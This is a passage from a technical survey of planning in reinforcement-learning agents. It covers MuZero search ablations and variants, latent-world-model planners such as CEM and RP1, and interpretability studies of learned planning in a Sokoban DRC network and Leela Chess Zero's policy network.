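MuZero's search both chooses moves and provides better targets for training the policy. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these contributions in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, Sokoban and 9×9 Go. The paper scaled scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

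| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None; training targets looked one step ahead | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

An agent that trained with search but then acted straight from its policy kept about nine tenths of the full score. Searching at the moment of choice was important in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, but added little in most other tasks. In training, looking two steps ahead produced reasonable policies even in Sokoban and Go, so deep search trees weren't essential.

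More search could also make play worse. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents run 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below that of the normal search. (They did not repeat this test in Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that MuZero kept improving with up to 100 times its training search time.)

A search that examined every action equally would not neglect a move like C. Hamrick and colleagues tested this with breadth-first search, which expands all actions at one depth before going deeper, and performance fell sharply. In Sokoban, agents did much worse than when they followed their policy without searching, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model. The value estimates were probably unreliable in states that the policy rarely reached, and breadth-first search explored those states as much as familiar ones. A low prior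 can make a search miss a good move, but it also steers the search away from states with unreliable estimates.

He and colleagues found a similar weakness in the learned model itself. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. The model predicted the agent's own rewards well over short horizons but less well over longer ones. Its errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating policies the same agents learned later. If the model gives a better policy a poor score, searching deeper won't reveal that the policy is better.

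They then removed the priors' influence by treating all actions as equally likely, and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. Search still worked to some degree on the pole task but failed completely on the other two. With the learned priors restored, search improved on the policy alone in both control tasks, though much less than search with the true dynamics. In Breakout, it never beat the policy.

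By then, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) had already matched MuZero's Atari results without deep search in *Muesli*. Their agent learned a model during training but chose its actions directly from its policy. This agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit of planning came during training.

Guei and colleagues later suggested that MuZero plays so well with an inaccurate model because its search averages many value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so averages over 15 or more imagined steps had much smaller errors than single estimates. Averaging made little difference in Pong, but the errors there stayed within bounds. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman declined once searches used thousands of simulations.

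### Searching a sample of the actions

MuZero's original search needs a list of all the actions, so it can't handle continuous controls such as a robot's joints. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which searches only a small sample of the actions. It worked on simulated robots, and it still played Go well when it searched only a small fraction of the legal moves.

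The search has to correct for how it chose the sample. If it draws actions from its own policy, likely actions already appear more often, so weighting each one by the policy's probability would count that probability twice. Hubert and colleagues therefore multiply that weight by β̂/β, where β̂ is the action's share of the sample and β is the probability of drawing it. As the number of samples K grows, the result approaches that of a search over all actions, with a typical error proportional to 1/√K.

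If the program draws 20 actions from the policy in the three-move example, the chance that C appears at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. This is unlikely in any one decision, but the program would sample C many times over thousands of training games.

In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that AlphaZero's policy can fail to improve if the search doesn't visit every action at the first step. Their algorithms, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, draw k actions without repetition. They add a random number G(a), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to each action's logit (the network's raw score, before conversion to a probability) and keep the k actions with the highest totals.

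The search then gives each of these actions an equal number of simulations, drops the worse half and repeats. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applied the method to designing chemical plants, used 200 simulations per decision. Sixteen actions got 3 simulations each, the best eight got 6 more, the best four got 12 more and the last two got 28 more. The search ranks actions by the sum of their logit, their random number and a term for their estimated value, so an action with a low prior can survive if its estimated value is high enough.

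The sample has room for 16 moves and only three are legal, so C is certain to get a few simulations. In Go, which often has hundreds of legal moves, a move with a prior of 0.001 would usually be left out of the sample.

This procedure also suits the decision better. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) explains that the original selection rule was designed to minimise cumulative regret, the total loss from every choice along the way. That goal makes sense for a gambler who pays for each pull of a slot machine. In a search, trying a bad move only uses computing time, and what matters is the quality of the move the agent finally plays.

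The new method also changed training. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that the Gumbel versions use the estimated action values as the target for the policy, because visit counts make a poor target when the search visits so few actions. Danihelka and colleagues matched the best results on Go, chess and Atari, and did much better than earlier methods when the search was small. The agent played Go strongly with only two or four simulations per move, according to He and colleagues.

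### Searching over multi-step options

A search can also look further ahead by taking several steps at once. The network in OptionZero, by Huang and colleagues, proposes at most one multi-step option in each state, a fixed sequence of actions that the policy would follow with a probability above one half. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.8 at every step, three steps have a combined probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 and four have 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so the option is three steps long. The network predicts this sequence directly, without working through the states in between.

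During selection, the program chooses a single action with MuZero's formula. If that action begins the proposed option, the program makes a second comparison to decide whether to take only that action or the entire sequence. A single call to the dynamics function then predicts the state at the end of the option and the total discounted reward along the way.

Huang and colleagues tested OptionZero on 26 Atari games, scoring each game so that random play counts as 0% and a human player as 100%. OptionZero's mean score was 1,054% with options of up to three steps and 1,026% with options of up to six, compared with 923% for MuZero. The three-step version thus scored about 14% higher than MuZero, and allowing longer options didn't improve the score.

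Each option follows the policy's most probable actions, so OptionZero searches further ahead along actions the agent already favors. An option that began with move C could never pass the threshold of one half. The actions in each option are fixed in advance and don't depend on what the agent observes along the way, which makes these options simpler than the multi-step options that Sutton and colleagues defined.

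### Optimising a whole sequence of actions

Many robot planners take a complete sequence of actions, predict where it leads and then adjust it, rather than building a tree. They often make these predictions with a latent world model, which compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how actions change that state. Unlike MuZero's model, the latent models in the experiments below did not learn from rewards, so the planner needs a separate measure of success. A common choice is the distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of an image showing the goal.

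A standard way to improve the action sequence is the cross-entropy method (CEM). In *IMWM* (Gao, Han et al., 2026), the planner draws 300 random action sequences from a bell curve and uses its model to predict the result of each. It keeps the best 30, fits a new bell curve to them and draws again. After 30 rounds, it has predicted the results of 300 × 30 = 9,000 sequences, or "rollouts".

Gao and colleagues tested whether a perfect model would make this planner succeed. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, success in moving a cube with a robot arm rose only from 66.2% to 76.8%. In a two-room navigation task, it fell slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%. In 127 of the 139 failed cube attempts, at both of the recorded planning points, the search generated no candidate sequence that reached the goal, even though the model could have predicted the result of a good plan.

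The remedy was to train a second network on demonstrations to recognise promising actions. In most cases, the planner also started its search from the actions in a similar demonstration. This approach raised success to 94.7% on the cube and 99.2% in the two rooms with the original learned world model. These experiments used a single search budget, and a larger one might have found more of the missing plans.

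RP1, a planner published in August 2026, learns how to improve a plan instead of sampling thousands of them. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, describe a planner that starts with a sequence of zeros and revises it repeatedly:

aₖ₊₁ = clip[aₖ + F(aₖ, vₖ, gₖ)]

Here aₖ is the entire action sequence after k revisions. The world model predicts its final state, and a second network, the critic, estimates the remaining cost vₖ, which is lower when the goal is fewer steps away. The gradient gₖ shows how a small change to each action would alter that cost. The learned network F proposes each revision, and "clip" keeps the actions within a range that the world model covers. Ordinary gradient descent always moves the plan in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest, but F can learn when that direction is misleading.

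RP1 used 9 rollouts per decision, while CEM, the strongest competitor overall, used 9,000. The table gives success rates with LeWorldModel, one of the two world models tested. In TwoRoom, an agent must find its way through a doorway. In Reacher, a two-part arm must move into a target position, and in Cube, a robot arm must move a cube.

| Task | CEM with latent distance | CEM with the critic | RP1 |
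|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 25 steps away | 84.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Reacher, strict tolerance | 80.3% | 63.3% | 95.3% |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |

The Cube results look less impressive given that a planner that does nothing succeeds 56.0% of the time at 25 steps and 45.3% at 100. RP1 was also not always the best planner. With the other world model, PLDM, it reached 98.0% in the shorter TwoRoom task, while CEM with the critic reached 100%.

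Much of the improvement in TwoRoom came from the critic. Two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together in latent space but many steps apart. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction alone doesn't prevent this. Suppose the agent is at (0, 0) in latent space, one goal is at (1, 0), and another is at (0, 2). Stretching the first coordinate tenfold moves the first goal to (10, 0), making it the farther of the two. Stretching the model's predictions in the same way leaves them exactly as accurate.

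Although RP1 used a thousand times fewer rollouts than CEM, it planned only 13 times faster for a single robot, because a graphics processor can run many of CEM's rollouts at once. With 50 planners sharing the processor, RP1 was 67 times faster. Sommer and Schilling took the competing methods' rollout budgets from earlier work and did not test how well CEM would do with fewer rollouts, so the comparison may overstate how many CEM needs. RP1 also requires new training for each world model and each distance to the goal.

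A planner that optimises against a learned model can also exploit the model's mistakes. In some failed Cube attempts, the gripper missed the cube, but LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. Sommer and Schilling collected new attempts, including such failures, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. The success rate at 25 steps rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM.

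## Can an agent with no built-in search learn to plan?

MuZero and RP1 plan because engineers gave them a world model and a procedure for using it. A model-free agent is given neither, so if it plans, it must have learned to do so during training. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the agent moves through a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can push one box at a time but can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In the version that Guez and colleagues used, the playable area is 8×8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

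Guez and colleagues trained a network called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square with those at the eight squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. An extra connection gives each layer a summary of the whole board. The three layers run in order, and the network repeats this sequence, called a "tick", three times before each move. A final set of weights turns the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of the return. The network has no built-in component that predicts the next board or builds a search tree.

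After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. A ResNet, a deep image-processing network with no memory, solved 96%. I2A, an agent with an explicit world model, solved 84%, and ATreeC, whose network has the shape of a search tree, solved 57%. DRC also generalized well to levels unlike those in training. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with 34% for I2A in earlier work.

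The most suggestive result came when Guez and colleagues gave the network extra time to compute by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the board stayed the same. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A memory network without the grid layout did not improve with the same extra steps.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found a gain of 4.7% with six extra steps. The gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Without the extra time, the agent failed some levels that it could otherwise solve, and in these it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The agent therefore seems to use the time to avoid tempting mistakes, but we can't tell from its behaviour alone what the network computes while it waits.

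### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and looked for a plan inside it, guessing that the network would store the plan square by square. Besides the probes for the agent's own steps, described earlier, they trained a second set to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not.

Nothing further happens on most squares in a level, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real moves and raises few false alarms, and which has a maximum of 1. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions, using only the 32 numbers at the square being predicted. Probes given the raw board scored no more than 0.42, even with a 3×3 patch of squares.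 For the agent's own steps, the second-layer probes scored 0.82 to 0.83.

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box down a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the plan sent the box by a longer route. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. These are hand-picked examples from levels the researchers designed, so they show that such revisions happen but not how often.

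The network stores its plan by location rather than by time. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The plan marks directions on squares of the board, and the agent follows the direction marked on its current square.

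### Extra time improves the plan

Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely over these ticks. The ability to improve plans this way appeared early in training, around when the agent began to solve more levels if given extra time.

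A set of corridor levels tested what the extra computation was for. In each level, one box stands next to a target at the corridor's entrance, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target brings an immediate reward but seals the corridor. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor length was 2, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded route grew backward from the far end, and the agent's plan for the first box changed when that route reached the entrance. A stored habit of keeping corridor entrances clear would not obviously need more time for longer corridors.

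The agent also sometimes creates extra time by walking in a circle, returning to the same square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of them in the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared each step of a cycle with a step from another level at the same point in play. The decoded plans were worse at the start of cycles, with an F1 score of 0.51 against 0.68 for the comparison steps, but then improved about 60% faster per step.

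If the agent circles because it needs more computation, standing still should work just as well. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait six steps first, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced individual cycles with waits of the same length, the agent then followed the same route as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Some of the remaining cycles may be accidents.

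### Steering the agent onto a worse route

A decoded plan might still play no part in choosing moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route, and a direction vector to only the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

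| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better than the random probes in every layer, though the random probes sometimes worked too. The random probes' results for the agent's path varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the network must have supplied the rest. In their examples, the decoded plans changed to follow the long route.

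Steering could also make the agent play better. In another 200 levels with corridors, the agent solved none without extra time to compute. Adding an arrow that pointed into the corridor entrance, or one that moved the nearby box aside, supplied the result of the missing computation and let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, changing the plan at many different moments in difficult standard levels to try to turn the next move in each of the other three directions. For boxes, the move changed as intended in 49.3% of attempts, and at least one of the three directions worked in 82.5% of cases. Changes that would have left a box stuck often failed. For the agent's own steps, the corresponding figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

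This seems to conflict with the findings of Bush and colleagues, who steered the agent's path more easily than the box's route. Much of the difference probably comes from the specially built levels, where the agent had to walk to the boxes before pushing any of them. In ordinary play, the agent is often pushing a box, and the box's route then largely determines where the agent steps.

### Path channels

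The probes found the plan by combining many numbers at each square. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same DRC has a simpler code. Each layer stores 32 numbers at every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers by hand.

The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which mark future moves. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Of the path channels, 20 represent box moves, 10 represent the agent's moves and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels include some for the positions of targets and for the agent's immediate next move, as well as 21 that they couldn't interpret.

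Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves from 10 to 50 steps away. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the short-term channel holds the direction for the earlier crossing and a long-term channel holds the later one. Once the first box has crossed, the later direction moves into the short-term channel.

To test whether the agent relied on this stored plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. The same operation on the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Part of that gap comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing 37 of them chosen at random still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

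Changing path channels directly also worked better than steering along a probe's direction. Changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using probes. Changing the agent channels redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using probes. The researchers conclude that the probes had put some weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. This partly explains why steering the agent's path had only a weak effect in 2024.

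### How a route grows

The weights between path channels explain how the network builds a route. In each layer, a 3×3 grid of weights called a kernel determines how the values around a square affect its new value. Kernels that read the board place the first arrows beside boxes and targets. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these arrows into paths, one square at a time.

If a "box right" arrow is on one square, the forward kernel adds another to the square on its right, where the box would arrive. The backward kernel adds one to the square on its left, where the box would have come from. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them. These kernels together encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of what a world model would contain.

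Walls produce negative values in the path channels, which stop paths from running through the walls. The extension kernels also pass negative values back along a path that has hit a wall, erasing its last few arrows. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process in a 20×20 level, where a path growing backward from the target went straight past a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative signal travelled back and weakened the path, and a different path then grew from the junction. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and routed it through the wall.

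They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when an arrow had suddenly faded next to a negative value. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. Short-term arrows can also fade because arrows that share a square suppress one another until only the strongest remains, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they removed the weights between "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

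The agent channels copy the chosen box route, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand to push, and add a path from the agent to the box. Other channels select the arrow at the agent's current square, which becomes the next move.

### A small level, traced by hand

The following level is small enough to show these steps. Solid walls surround the 4×4 area.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
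| **1** | floor | agent | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | box | floor | floor |
| **3** | floor | floor | wall | wall |
| **4** | floor | floor | floor | target |

The agent can start moving the box on b2 towards the target by pushing it right or down. Pushing it right is a trap, because once the box reaches d2, walls to the right and below will prevent the agent from ever moving it again.

The table below simplifies what the network would do. It shows one square of growth per round and omits arrows that don't affect the outcome. The real network updates everything together and can extend a path by several squares before a move.

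| Round | Path to the right | Path down | Path back from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "right" on b2 | "down" on b2 | "right" on c4 |
| 2 | "right" on c2 | "down" on b3 | "right" on b4 |
| 3 | blocked at d2, which turns negative | meets the path from the target at b4 | meets the path from the box |
| 4 | negative signal erases the arrow on c2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 5 | negative signal weakens the arrow on b2 | wins at b2 | unchanged |

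As an invented example of the last step, suppose "right" on b2 has a strength of 0.6 and "down" has 0.5. The negative signal takes 0.5 from "right", leaving 0.1. If each arrow then subtracts its rival's strength, "down" ends at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and "right" at 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so "down" survives. Without the negative signal, "right" would have ended at 0.1 and "down" at −0.1, and the agent would have pushed the box towards the trap.

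The remaining arrows point down on b2 and b3, then right on b4 and c4. The agent pushes the box down twice, walks around through a3 to a4, and pushes it right twice. As the box moves, the network erases the arrows the box has already followed.

### How the map differs from a decision tree

The network stores only the present board, with possible pushes marked on it, so the routes to the right and down share one map. A tree search on this level would also store future boards. For example, one node would hold the board after two pushes to the right, with the box on d2 and the agent on c2, and further branches would start from that position.

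A map of directions takes much less space than a list of every possible move sequence. The solution takes six moves, and with four possible moves at each step, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences. A map with four directions on each of 16 squares needs only 64 values for the boxes and another 64 for the agent. The network can also extend paths for several boxes in the same tick, while a standard tree search usually expands one node at a time.

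Sharing a map is a drawback when one push changes what is possible elsewhere. A tree keeps a separate record of free squares for each branch, but in the network, paths that depend on different futures occupy the same squares, and the separate short-term and long-term channels only partly keep them apart. The agent still solves most levels, so it handles many of these conflicts, but the researchers have not worked out how it decides when to leave one box and work on another.

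Another difference is that the agent works from both ends, while MuZero's search only goes forward. Programmers have long used bidirectional search because two short searches can take much less computation than one long one. With four moves at each step, a ten-step forward search covers about a million sequences, but two five-step searches that meet in the middle cover only 2 × 4⁵, or 2,048. Sokoban suits this method because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

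The network also compares routes differently from a tree search, which adds up rewards along each branch. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a tree search scores a route 0.6 lower if it is six steps longer. The strength of a path in DRC does not include this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner, and the completed route then suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues separated the effect of how quickly a route is completed from that of its length by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route, whose arrows arrived with greater strength. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter route.

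Finishing a route early may also make the network slow to switch to a better one. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way in their examples. But when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept the old plan. They suggest that the network may treat a completed route as needing no further work.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this process is search. Bush and colleagues call it search and argue that the agent meets all three of their conditions for planning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it was not search. They took search to require generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value, and they had found no sign of a value for each plan. The benefit of extra time also didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had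 to examine in a level.

The 2025 work narrows this disagreement. The network holds competing paths, and their strengths act somewhat like action values, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. But the network compares arrows separately at each square, and those arrows may belong to unfinished routes. The evidence is therefore strong for planning in the looser sense but weak for a search that scores complete plans.

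### How far the result extends

DRC's design makes this kind of plan easy to learn. Each part of its memory corresponds to a square on the board, and its 3×3 kernels connect neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. Guez and colleagues chose a network whose shape matched the game, though they did not write a planning algorithm. When they replaced the grid-shaped memory with a flat one, the success rate on standard levels fell from 99% to 74%.

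The result appears to hold across networks of that design. After studying one network in detail, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found similar numbers of path channels in all four, along with the forward and backward kernels. The method was less exact than inspection by hand, with an F1 of 0.74 for box and agent channels in the original network. In that network, the winner-takes-all pattern had appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

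The kernels also explain a failure on larger boards. With a new output stage that could handle other board sizes, DRC solved zigzag levels up to 15×15 squares but failed on larger ones, because the path signals faded with distance. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25×25. A larger multiplier could make the signals chaotic and leave the plan stuck in a loop. The agent had therefore learned a method that works beyond its training levels, but its weights were tuned to the route lengths it saw in training.

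There is less evidence from other networks and games. The 2024 study found that probes of a ResNet that plays Sokoban could predict future box moves with an F1 score of 0.85. A ResNet has no memory, so it computes its plan afresh at every move and can't improve it by waiting. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet and preliminary probe results from a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a maze game with moving ghosts. The full account of how a plan grows, loses its bad branches and determines the next move comes only from DRC in Sokoban. A network with a different structure might learn another method, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an environment that suits its design less well.

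## Does a chess network look ahead when it picks a move?

The Sokoban network can carry a plan from one move to the next and improve it, but a chess network that chooses each move in a single pass through its layers has to fit any look-ahead into that pass. The most closely studied example is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Leela normally uses this network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's, but researchers can switch the search off and have the program play the move to which the network gives the highest probability.

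The network still plays well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a slightly smaller Leela policy network reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess without search, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

### A network trained to predict a search

Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that controls how much information passes from one to the other.

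The network has two main outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, based on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

Leela's developers trained the network on games in which an earlier version searched before every move. Like MuZero's policy, it learned to match the search's visit counts, in this case by reducing the cross-entropy

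loss = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

where p(a) is the share of visits that went to move a and q(a) is the network's probability. Suppose a search finds that sacrificing a knight forces checkmate, and gives the sacrifice 720 of its 800 visits. The target is 90%, even though the immediate effect of the move is to lose a knight. If the network gives the sacrifice 5%, this move contributes 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 to the loss. If it gives 90%, the contribution falls to 0.09.

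The visit counts reflect what happens several moves later, but the network has to predict them from the current position. It could work out some of the consequences, or it could learn which patterns of pieces usually make a sacrifice succeed. The loss is the same for both methods if they give the same probabilities.

### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where simple patterns would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play. In these experiments, a "move" is one player's turn, so the third move is the starting player's second.

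The researchers used a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, to filter the puzzles. They dropped a puzzle if the small network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if the large network gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

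This selection makes the experiments possible, because the researchers know which future moves to look for. It also limits the claim to difficult tactical positions that the network solves, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. The filter also favoured puzzles with sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects described below were generally much weaker in the other 17%.

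### Tracing a later move through the network

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight never touches h4, but if the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output. They then copied the activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct move.

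In early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the most important square was often the third move's landing square, h4 in the example. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, patching the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%. In late layers, the first move's landing square mattered most.

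One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, helps explain this shift. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting only this connection's weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This change had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked information leaving its landing square through the rook heads, except for the connection needed to represent the move itself. In puzzles with longer lines, this kind of blocking reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network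 therefore seems to use some information about what a piece could do after a future move.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move, the best move two turns ahead, from the activations. The probe first predicted the landing square, using its relation to the first move's landing square, and then the square the piece would leave. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Given the patching and ablation results, the network probably uses the information the probe detected.

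### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and focused mostly on its third move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns.

Patching the fifth move's landing square had a clear effect in many puzzles. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Seven moves seems near the limit of what the network can use, or at least of what these methods can detect.

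The results depended heavily on the position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The fifth move's square had its strongest effect when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that made the third move and the player then moved to a different square. If the player recaptured on the square of the fourth move, the effect almost disappeared. The third move showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the network reuses part of the same mechanism at different depths.

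Which attention heads mattered also depended on the position. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most in lines that led to checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer mattered more in lines that did not. In three-move puzzles where each move landed on a different square, no single head had a strong effect.

Cruz then tested whether the network considers more than one line, using puzzles where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how each line would continue. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these conditions.

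With the two first moves labeled A and B, patching the third-move square of B's line often raised the probability of A, and vice versa. Later moves in both lines therefore affected the choice of first move. However, Leela's probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering B's score raises A's probability even if A's score stays the same. The network could score the two lines separately and compare them only when it converts scores into probabilities. Head 12 fits this account, because in these puzzles it carried information within each line but showed little sign of carrying it between them.

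The experiments show that the network's choice can depend on information about several future moves and on more than one line of play. Cruz acknowledges that they can't determine whether the network truly plans or recognises sophisticated patterns.

### Reading a policy from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of positions where the network represents a winning line but doesn't play the line's first move.

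They used the logit lens, which shows what the network would play if its computation stopped early. To read the policy after layer 8, for example, they let the later layers add nothing and passed the result through the usual policy head. This gave them a complete set of move probabilities after each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14.

Playing strength rose slowly between layers 5 and 10, then much faster. In a tournament between these policies, the rating was 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

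The preferred move often changed from layer to layer. In one puzzle, early layers favored captures, layers 9 and 10 favored a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favored a quiet rook move. The final layer gave 88% probability to the correct move, a knight sacrifice. These readings show which moves the activations support at each layer, but not that the network tries out those moves in order, as a tree search would.

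### Forgotten puzzles

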